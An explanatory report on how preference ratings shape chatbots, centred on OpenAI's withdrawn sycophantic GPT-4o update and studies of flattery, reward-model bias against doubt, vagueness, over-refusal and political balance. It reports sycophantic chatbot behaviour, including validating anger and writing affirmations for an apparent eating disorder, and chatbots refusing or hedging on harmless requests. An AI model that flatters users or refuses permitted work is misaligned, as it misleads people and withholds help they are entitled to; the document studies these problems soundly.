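Eager answers can still be bland in other ways. A long answer with many bullet points may be vague, and style control adjusts for the length and bullets but doesn't measure whether the answer is specific. Companies that tune their models on the same voters may also end up with chatbots that sound alike. A chatbot that greets every question with delight stands out only until others do the same, and voters shown two of them can show that they'd prefer something else only by marking both as bad.

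## When a chatbot scored well in tests and failed in use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the cost of accuracy or good advice. The update had done well when OpenAI tried it on a sample of users. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

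### How thumbs-up data entered the training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of each user.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

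A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). If the split changes to 60% and 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6), and training pushes the model toward flattery.

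OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Ratings of a competitor's chatbot make the explanation more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings for Claude and found that conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

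### The test results and the testers' doubts

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

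Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, thought this one "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI trusted the favourable user data over its testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had added thumbs data to the training and then used it as one of the test's measures. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them, whether or not it has become more useful. An advertiser would have the same problem if it rewrote a commercial to raise its persuasion score and then cited the new score as proof that the commercial would sell.

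OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of somebody posing as a person with an eating disorder. Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem.

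By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy to its launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some volunteers try updates early. Poor behaviour could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good. In its first post, the company also said it would change how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

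### A passed pretest and a failed product

OpenAI's case is the closest chatbot equivalent of an ad that passes its pretest and fails in the market. OpenAI trusted a good score and overruled its experts' doubts, whereas Apple's agency ignored a terrible score for the "1984" ad because it trusted its own judgement. Advertising people tell few stories about ads that tested well and sold poorly, perhaps because such ads are soon forgotten.

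The chatbot case differs from the advertising one in two ways. First, OpenAI noticed the problem within days, while an advertiser may need months of sales data to learn that a campaign has failed, and even then may not know whether to blame the ad. Second, people complained that ChatGPT was gushing, and hardly anyone would have called it dull or too cautious. It was inoffensive only in that it seldom contradicted users.

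It is also unclear how badly the update failed with the average user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand disliked the new personality enough to complain, that would be 500,000 people. Their complaints could fill the news for a week while hardly affecting the average in an A/B test. OpenAI did not report whether typical users became less satisfied after the release or made worse decisions. The A/B test missed something OpenAI cared about, but researchers need an outside criterion to find out whether the preferred model served people worse. Such a criterion is much harder to find for a chatbot than for soap, where researchers can use sales.

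### Preferred in a comparison, popular on a website

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used votes to measure engagement with 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. Because a popular question brings votes to all its answers, they ranked each answer against others to the same question. They sorted the answers into four levels of engagement, then asked four language models to write answers aimed at each level.

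In one part of the study, 100 students compared 134 of these AI answers with real answers to the same questions. For each pair, they chose the answer that looked more like a real user's and the one they would rather like or endorse. The majority judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of pairs but preferred it in 60.4%, with a margin of error from 52.0% to 68.3%. By calculation from the published percentages, the majority found the real answer more human-like but preferred the AI answer in 74 of the 134 pairs.

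This challenges the assumption that readers dislike text that sounds like a machine. It may also help explain how a chatbot can win votes while people complain about its style. But an answer can sound like a machine and still be useful, so the 93.3% figure doesn't show that the students preferred worse answers. The students also answered both questions on the same page, so their response to the first may have influenced their response to the second.

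When the researchers asked for a more popular answer, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. But in the engagement data, which show how readers voted on real answers outside an experiment, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. Emotional appeal was associated with more votes, and vivid or memorable wording had a stronger association.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a program to predict the engagement level of AI answers from these features, then used it to rank real ones. The correlation between its ranking and the actual ranking was −0.073, so it had learned almost nothing about what real readers vote for. Language models acting as judges, given four real answers to a question, picked the most popular one between 8% and 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

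The study can't show that the students' preferences were wrong and the websites' readers were right, because nobody posted the AI answers on the sites, where they might have become very popular. The two groups were also doing different things. The students had to compare two answers, while a visitor to Reddit can scroll past anything that looks like an effort to read. Alan Hedges had made much the same objection to ad pretests, that people in a test pay attention because somebody asked them to.

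Votes on a website also have weaknesses as a criterion. They depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how the site displayed it, and a joke can get more votes than a correct explanation of how to fix a boiler. Engagement is another kind of approval, and it is weak evidence of whether the reader was better off.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

A more basic objection is that some ratings don't record a preference at all. In the conference paper *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on 60 years of research into opinion surveys. People asked about an unfamiliar issue often answer to be cooperative, then answer differently a few months later. Psychologists call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

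The researchers looked for both in existing ratings. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot answers rated on a 100-point scale, some people rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. Their scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, one person rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Among the inconsistent pairs, 44 involved the same prompt, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive, so a developer testing whether people dislike hedging would get different results from this rater at different times.

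Random votes need not do much harm if developers collect enough votes. Suppose 80% of people with a real preference choose answer A over answer B, but 30% of all voters have no preference and choose at random. A still wins 71% of the votes. Voters without a preference distort the result more if they all use the same shortcut. Suppose two answers are equally good and voters with real preferences split evenly, but the other 30% choose the longer answer nine times out of ten. The longer answer then wins 62% of the votes, and a reward model trained on those votes will learn to favor longer answers.

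Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence that inconsistency can bias results in this way. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

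Part of that link could come from the scale, since someone who rates every request close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. The participants also rated requests, not answers, and the researchers say they don't know whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

Their argument doesn't explain the GPT-4o update either. A person can have a stable preference for flattery. Retesting would confirm the preference, and training on it would still produce a sycophantic chatbot.

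### What happens after the flattery

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable chatbots and measured outcomes other than approval. In the best-known work, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined advice about personal conflicts. The researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

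The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

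People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to use the same adviser again. But they were less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

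This is good evidence that ratings and judgement can move in opposite directions. It is strongest for the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged the user to be in the wrong. In the live chats, some participants may really have been right, and a chatbot that talked them out of an apology may have done no harm. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether any relationship improved. They also compared supportive replies only with disapproving ones, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from flattery and how much from criticism.

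In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. In their main experiment, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose problems where uncritical support could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep.

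Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding throughout the three weeks. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral chatbot (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70). If you picked one person from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional well-being, intellectual humility or time spent with others.

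Three weeks of flattery slightly lowered participants' social satisfaction and had no detectable effect on most of the other measures. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so it would be good to see the result repeated. Participants rated the chatbot highly but showed none of the benefits one might expect from better advice.

Two other long experiments found that pleasant conversation did people little lasting good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues had people talk for a month to chatbots that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by 2.53 percentage points more during a conversation, but this advantage shrank with repetition, and they brought no long-term gain in well-being.

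Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 people in Britain a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. For serious problems and high-stakes advice, the figure was 60%, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. When the researchers asked again two weeks later, those who had discussed these topics were no better off than those who had merely chatted. Many other things affect a person's well-being over two weeks, so advice from one conversation could be useful without a detectable effect on this measure. But because so many people followed the advice, bad advice would have consequences.

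There is less evidence about learning and skilled work. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an experiment in which sycophantic help could prevent novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. In their own work, they set up four versions of one GPT model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, the "baseline" version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

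The researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer. The objective version was still right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. But when 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version, they rated the objective one lowest. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of five, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. People presumably didn't know how accurate each version was, and the discussions were about opinions, so they weren't knowingly favouring wrong answers. They may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its independence.

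### Where a quick judgement works

Defenders of preference ratings can argue that a user's first reaction is often a fair guide to usefulness, and some of the same research supports them. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four chatbots, and revise. A language model then graded the emails from zero to five, with no information about which chatbot had helped. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between groups. The objective chatbot's users added more words, but their emails scored only 0.027 points higher than the baseline group's, with a margin of error from −0.126 to 0.179. People who preferred the more agreeable chatbot would apparently have lost little by using it for an ordinary complaint about headphones.

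The four versions were also almost equally accurate, at 53% to 54%, on a test of general knowledge where nobody pushed them towards an answer. The large differences appeared only when somebody did push them. Somebody who asks a plain question and accepts the reply may therefore get the same facts from a charming chatbot as from a blunt one.

People also don't seem to want unlimited flattery. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline for respect, trust or satisfaction, although the baseline was already quite agreeable. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the most popular, with 54.6%, but the other 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging one. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they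 were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking about usefulness directly may therefore give developers a better signal than asking which chatbot people like.

Experts sometimes agree with the public too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, two studies with 210 participants, experts ranked chatbots' advice on well-being above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and for effectiveness. The advice was for somebody else, so flattery was less likely to influence the experts. They also ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. It seems they could notice that a chatbot was too agreeable and still think its advice was better. Like the voters, though, they judged the advice before anyone had followed it.

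After the update failed, OpenAI still thought the thumbs data were often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A user can tell at once that a program won't run or that the chatbot misread the question, but can't quickly tell that an argument with a sister called for an apology. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect ratings to be reliable when one answer is clearly better than the other, and in PRISM 80% of the repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down because people may give one for either a correct answer or a compliment.

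## Hedging and vagueness: what people reward and what their stand-ins reward

Critics who find chatbots too cautious often blame the people who rate them. They argue that a definite answer will sometimes be wrong or offend somebody, so raters prefer one that mentions many views and recommends seeing a professional. Training on those ratings would then teach the chatbot to hedge.

On most questions, human raters mark down refusals, slightly mark down expressions of doubt, and seem indifferent to warnings. Reward models and LLM judges, which stand in for people during training, favour vague answers much more often than people do. Reward models also penalize doubt heavily.

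### How doubt lowers a score

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) provided the first careful evidence in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched four preference datasets that developers had used to train a public reward model for phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure") and of certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). Doubt appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, so a response containing doubt was the chosen one about 47% of the time. Emphatic certainty was also less common in chosen responses (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). Raters slightly preferred a plain statement to both.

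The reward model had a much larger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful statements means that the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. The test used very short responses, so the gap may be smaller for full answers. But training keeps pushing a chatbot towards whatever raises its score, so even a small penalty can eliminate a phrase that doesn't raise the score in some other way.

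Zhou and colleagues also asked three related GPT-3 models multiple-choice questions and told them to say how sure they were. The base model and the SFT model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the model trained with RLHF did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. This suggests that preference training made the models more assertive, although the companies may have changed other things between versions.

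Across nine chatbots from 2023, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. The chatbots rarely expressed any degree of confidence unless prompted to, so people who complain that chatbots hedge are probably thinking of disclaimers and lists of viewpoints rather than statements that a particular answer might be wrong.

Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from the 2024 study and the leader of a public ranking of reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. A reward model that can do the task should rank the four kinds of answer like this:

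right and direct ≥ right but doubtful ≥ wrong but doubtful ≥ wrong and direct

The five reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged, because they often scored a direct wrong answer above it. All five also scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than the reverse. A chatbot trained on such scores would get a higher score for stating a guess as a fact than for hedging it.

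A reward model can't always identify the right answer. Confidence can be a useful clue if chatbots sound confident mainly when they are right, but training that rewards confidence regardless of accuracy makes the clue less reliable.

Fein and colleagues found that they could remove much of the bias without retraining. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists for doubtful answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length one. This gave them a direction, *p*, that roughly represents doubt. They then removed that component from every response before the reward model scored it:

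h_new = h − (p · h) p

After this change, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher when they could identify the right answer, and answers that expressed doubt higher when they couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The bias against doubt therefore seems to be mostly a crude reaction to wording, and developers can apparently remove this bias without making the scores less accurate overall. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots on the corrected scores, so the effect on users is unknown.

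### Warnings, disclaimers and refusals

The PRISM ratings show how people responded to longer answers in their own conversations. Participants typed a request, saw answers from up to four models and rated each from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. They compared each person's ratings of answers to the same prompt, and adjusted for which of 21 models wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

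The table gives the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Phrases about differing views | +0.65 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Names and numbers per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

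Length had the largest effect, as it did on Chatbot Arena. The refusal category included phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "as an AI language model". Its penalty was 2.14 points per standard deviation, which is small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation. Most answers probably contained no such phrase, though, so a single one could move an answer by more than one standard deviation. The researchers measured the logarithm of one plus the number of phrases. If a standard deviation on that scale were 0.35, one phrase would lower the score by about 4 points and three would lower it by about 8.

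Caution phrases included "seek professional advice", "it is important to note" and words such as "risk" and "harmful". The margin of error for their estimated effect ran from about −0.3 to +0.4, so on average raters neither rewarded nor punished them much. An average near zero could hide opposite reactions. Raters may welcome a warning about mixing medicines but find the same tone irritating in an answer about pasta. Raters favored caution phrases slightly more when the user had written a longer prompt, which hints that reactions did vary with context.

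The results also cast doubt on the idea that people reward warnings because they value safety. Participants rated the importance of safe answers at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but answers with more caution phrases did not seem safer to them.

The word lists did not include "probably" or "perhaps", so the caution result concerns warnings more than doubt about facts. The study also can't prove that the phrases themselves changed the ratings. A refusal usually leaves out what the person wanted, and that missing content may matter more than the disclaimer. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, answers with refusal language still scored lower, but by only 0.81 points.

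The effect of refusal language also varied considerably between participants, with a standard deviation that Chen and colleagues estimated at 3.43 points. If those differences follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people gave higher ratings to answers with such language. This figure is rough because most participants had no more than six or seven conversations. Still, a developer who recruited an unusual group of raters could get the opposite result.

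*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared the features of chosen and rejected responses and found a weaker pattern, in which refusal did not strongly distinguish the two. A modest penalty for refusing could easily go undetected in a dataset where responses differ in many other ways. Neither study supports the claim that raters generally prefer a chatbot that declines to answer.

### When a hedge is useful

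Rewarding direct answers could still leave people worse off, because expressions of doubt can help them decide when to check. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game in which people could rely on an AI's answer or look it up. When the AI expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer. About 90% relied on plain statements, as many as relied on emphatic ones, so people apparently take an unhedged answer as a confident one.

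In a longer version of the game, people saw 50 answers and learned after each decision whether they had been right. When only the AI's right answers sounded certain and only its wrong ones sounded doubtful, players made the right decision 97% of the time. The researchers gave other groups five misleading answers early in the game. Players who saw wrong answers that sounded certain made the right decision 76% of the time in that part and 86% afterwards. Those who saw right answers that sounded doubtful did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, so the percentages are uncertain, but false certainty seems to have done more lasting harm.

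Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar benefit in a puzzle task. A person described a piece, and an AI that could see the pieces chose one. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual messages and no view of the board, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices. When the researchers added an exact description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt if the choice was wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

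The researchers could place those hedges well because they already knew which choices were wrong. The AI's own estimates of its uncertainty were little better than chance at identifying errors, and hedges placed using those estimates could do more harm than good. The AI models they tested asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns.

A preference test that lowers the score of every answer that expresses doubt would remove useful warnings along with useless ones. This partly supports the charge that the winning answers serve people worse, but their fault is false confidence, which is nearly the opposite of the blandness critics complain about.

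### Vague answers

A bias against doubt does not prevent vagueness. In the main experiment on vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features of chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Because these features tend to occur together in ordinary preference data, the researchers made pairs of answers meant to differ in only one.

The researchers made vague answers by having GPT-4o rewrite an existing answer so that it briefly touched on many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. They then had it rewrite the answer again to be precise, at about the same length. Comparing two rewritten texts reduces the risk that a result comes from the rewriting itself. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

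Four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time on average. Their rankings differed from the human majority's choice on more than half of the pairs, so their agreement with people was no better than chance. The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers far more often than people did.

This is the best evidence that the stand-ins for human raters favour a kind of blandness that people don't, but the human sample is small and unusual. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. All the questions used to test vagueness were about research on language technology, such as how researchers had studied generating clarifying questions. Because the questions required expertise, the three judges were the researchers who ran the experiment. They agreed with each other more often on vagueness than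 the paid participants did on any other feature, but they knew the field and presumably what the experiment was for.

A newcomer asking the same questions might prefer a broad overview. PRISM weakly supports this, because ordinary users gave slightly lower ratings to answers with more names and numbers (−0.51 points per standard deviation). But counting names and numbers is a crude way to measure specificity, and participants didn't find answers with more of them noticeably more factual. At least 24% of participants also wrote at some point that they wanted longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones.

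Formatting may explain part of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics ("Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications"), while the specific one is ordinary prose. The same reward models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time. If many of the vague answers had this layout, the layout would account for some of the 61%.

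It is less clear how reward models acquired their bias toward vague answers. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters favoured lists, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. But raters' choices don't seem to explain the bias toward vagueness. The relation between vagueness and their choices was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, where people chose vague answers much less often than the reward models did. Perhaps vague answers tend to mention more topics, and a reward model that can't evaluate the content scores them higher for covering more.

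Whatever caused the reward models' preference for vague answers, the researchers could reduce it. They took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the reward model to score it below the chosen one. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, the reward models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the human judges fell by about 23 points. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. A developer who wants specific answers can therefore train a reward model to favour them, provided someone checks for vagueness.

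### Political questions

Contested political questions are the most likely exception, because an answer that takes a side will displease people who disagree. The PRISM results also suggest this, since the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided conversations.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran a much larger experiment. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts about 20 disputed American issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Five chatbots answered each question in their usual way. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer, which gave a short paragraph from each side's perspective and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The researchers then asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions and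 had each rate four answers without knowing their source.

The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, split by which side of the issue the rater took.

| Answer | Raters on the more conservative side | Raters on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
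| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

If both sides count equally, the balanced answer averages about 0.69 and each one-sided answer 0.61. Ratings on these questions therefore favor an answer that withholds its own verdict, and a developer who trained on average approval would teach the chatbot to present both sides.

Pairwise votes would probably give a similar but less decisive result, because they count mild and strong preferences equally. One side mildly prefers the answer that agrees with it, while the other strongly prefers the balanced one. If everyone voted according to their side's average, the two answers would tie. But a side with a mild average preference usually divides its votes more than a side with a strong one, so the balanced answer would probably win.

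People also did more than tolerate the balanced answer. 42% of its ratings were very high, a larger share than for one-sided answers or the chatbots' usual ones. Only 4% were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided answers and 7% for the usual ones. Being even-handed wasn't enough, since Grok's usual answers were almost equally acceptable to both sides but got low approval from each. The balanced answers made a case for each position rather than just saying that the issue is complicated.

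Some people objected to the balance itself. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of one that took their side. Liberals' approval of the balanced answer on moving police funding to social services was 14% lower. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Another liked a Grok answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately "without trying to sugar-coat it".

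Balance also has an advantage only when the chatbot has no information about the user's opinion. If it could tell which side a user was on, it would get higher approval by agreeing (about 0.75 instead of 0.69). Many of the Reddit questions revealed the writer's opinion, and chatbots with access to earlier conversations have even more evidence of it. Ratings from a mixed group of people who didn't write the questions may therefore favour balance, while thumbs-up ratings from individual users favour agreement. A chatbot trained on both kinds of rating could learn to be both cautious and sycophantic.

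A second experiment suggests that people like neutral answers when they compare them directly. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on an experiment in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and raised users' reported satisfaction. It also made the answers more ambivalent, so people may want some hedging on political topics.

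Both studies measured what people thought of the answers, but not whether a balanced answer left readers better informed. For a question such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, how well an answer informs readers would be a more useful criterion than whether they approve of it.

### Where else hedging could come from

Raters' preferences may explain some caution about politics, but they don't explain why a chatbot would add disclaimers to ordinary answers. Some hedging is present before preference training. Base models learn from human writing, which often expresses doubt, and in the 2024 study they hedged more than the finished chatbots. Preference training seems to have reduced that kind of hedging.

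Developers can also write hedging into the rating criteria. UltraFeedback is a public collection of about 61,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) quotes its definition of honesty: models should "know what they (don't) know and express uncertainty towards the given problem". GPT-4o likewise rated some 270,000 pairs in the data for Tülu 3, an open model, on honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction-following.

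Under the more detailed grading instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the LLM judge must look for words such as "I guess" and "probably" and check whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. An answer can score well by being right and confident, or by identifying precisely where it might be wrong.

A rule like this could teach a chatbot to hedge. Suppose the judge gives 5 points for a confident right answer, 4 for a doubtful right one, 3 for a doubtful wrong one and 1 for a confident wrong one. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, it will average 1 + 4*p* points for sounding confident and 3 + *p* for expressing doubt, so expressing doubt scores higher whenever *p* is below two-thirds. These scores are invented, and honesty is only one of several things the judge grades. But under such a rule, the chatbot learns to hedge on hard questions. The reward models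 that Fein and colleagues tested would usually score the confident answer higher, however hard the question was.

Preference training can therefore teach a chatbot to hedge even if the public dislikes hedging, because the preferences may come from an LLM judge following a developer's written rule. Whether it does depends on how much weight the developer gives to honesty and whether the judge applies the rule as intended.

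Safety training is another plausible source of hedging and vagueness. Developers want a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, and it may respond the same way to harmless ones that look similar. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates the severity of refusals from 1 to 5, and level 2, a "soft" refusal, includes hedging and answers that leave out key details. To discourage refusals of harmless requests, the researchers averaged the score from a standard reward model with a score from an LLM judge that checked only for refusals. The reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against doubt, yet the researchers evidently didn't expect an ordinary preference score to solve the problem alone.

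The reasons chatbots give for refusing also fit a safety origin. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it tested justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. But a chatbot's stated reason for refusing may not be the actual cause, which weakens this evidence.

Ratings may still influence how a chatbot refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier user studies and reports that people generally prefer a refusal that includes an explanation and an alternative over a bare denial. If a safety rule requires the chatbot to refuse a request, raters can only compare one refusal with another. They will choose the longer and gentler one, so the chatbot learns to add explanations to its refusals, even though the same raters would have preferred a full answer.

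Companies and governments also set rules directly. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to provide "ideologically neutral" AI, and that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have tuned their models using their own tests of neutrality. A company with government customers would have a reason to avoid political opinions even if every rater enjoyed them. These rules and the ratings push in roughly the same direction on politics, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution comes from each.

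Legal caution is harder to identify from a chatbot's behaviour than the other causes of hedging. A company worried about liability and a company concerned only about users' safety would both want their chatbots to recommend a doctor or a lawyer, and would want it in the same answers. A developer could separate the other causes by training copies of one model with and without the safety data, the honesty rule and the human ratings, then counting the hedges in each.

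## Raters' taste for familiar text and how training magnifies it

Raters mostly dislike refusals and expressions of doubt, but they may still reward another kind of blandness, text that anybody could have written. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may say every time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this repetition arises because raters slightly prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias, and training turns that slight preference into a strong one.

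The idea has some support in psychology. People tend to like what they have encountered before, and they tend to judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. The preference for familiar things may also put odd ads at a disadvantage in pretests.

### How strong the taste is

Zhang and colleagues describe a rating with this formula:

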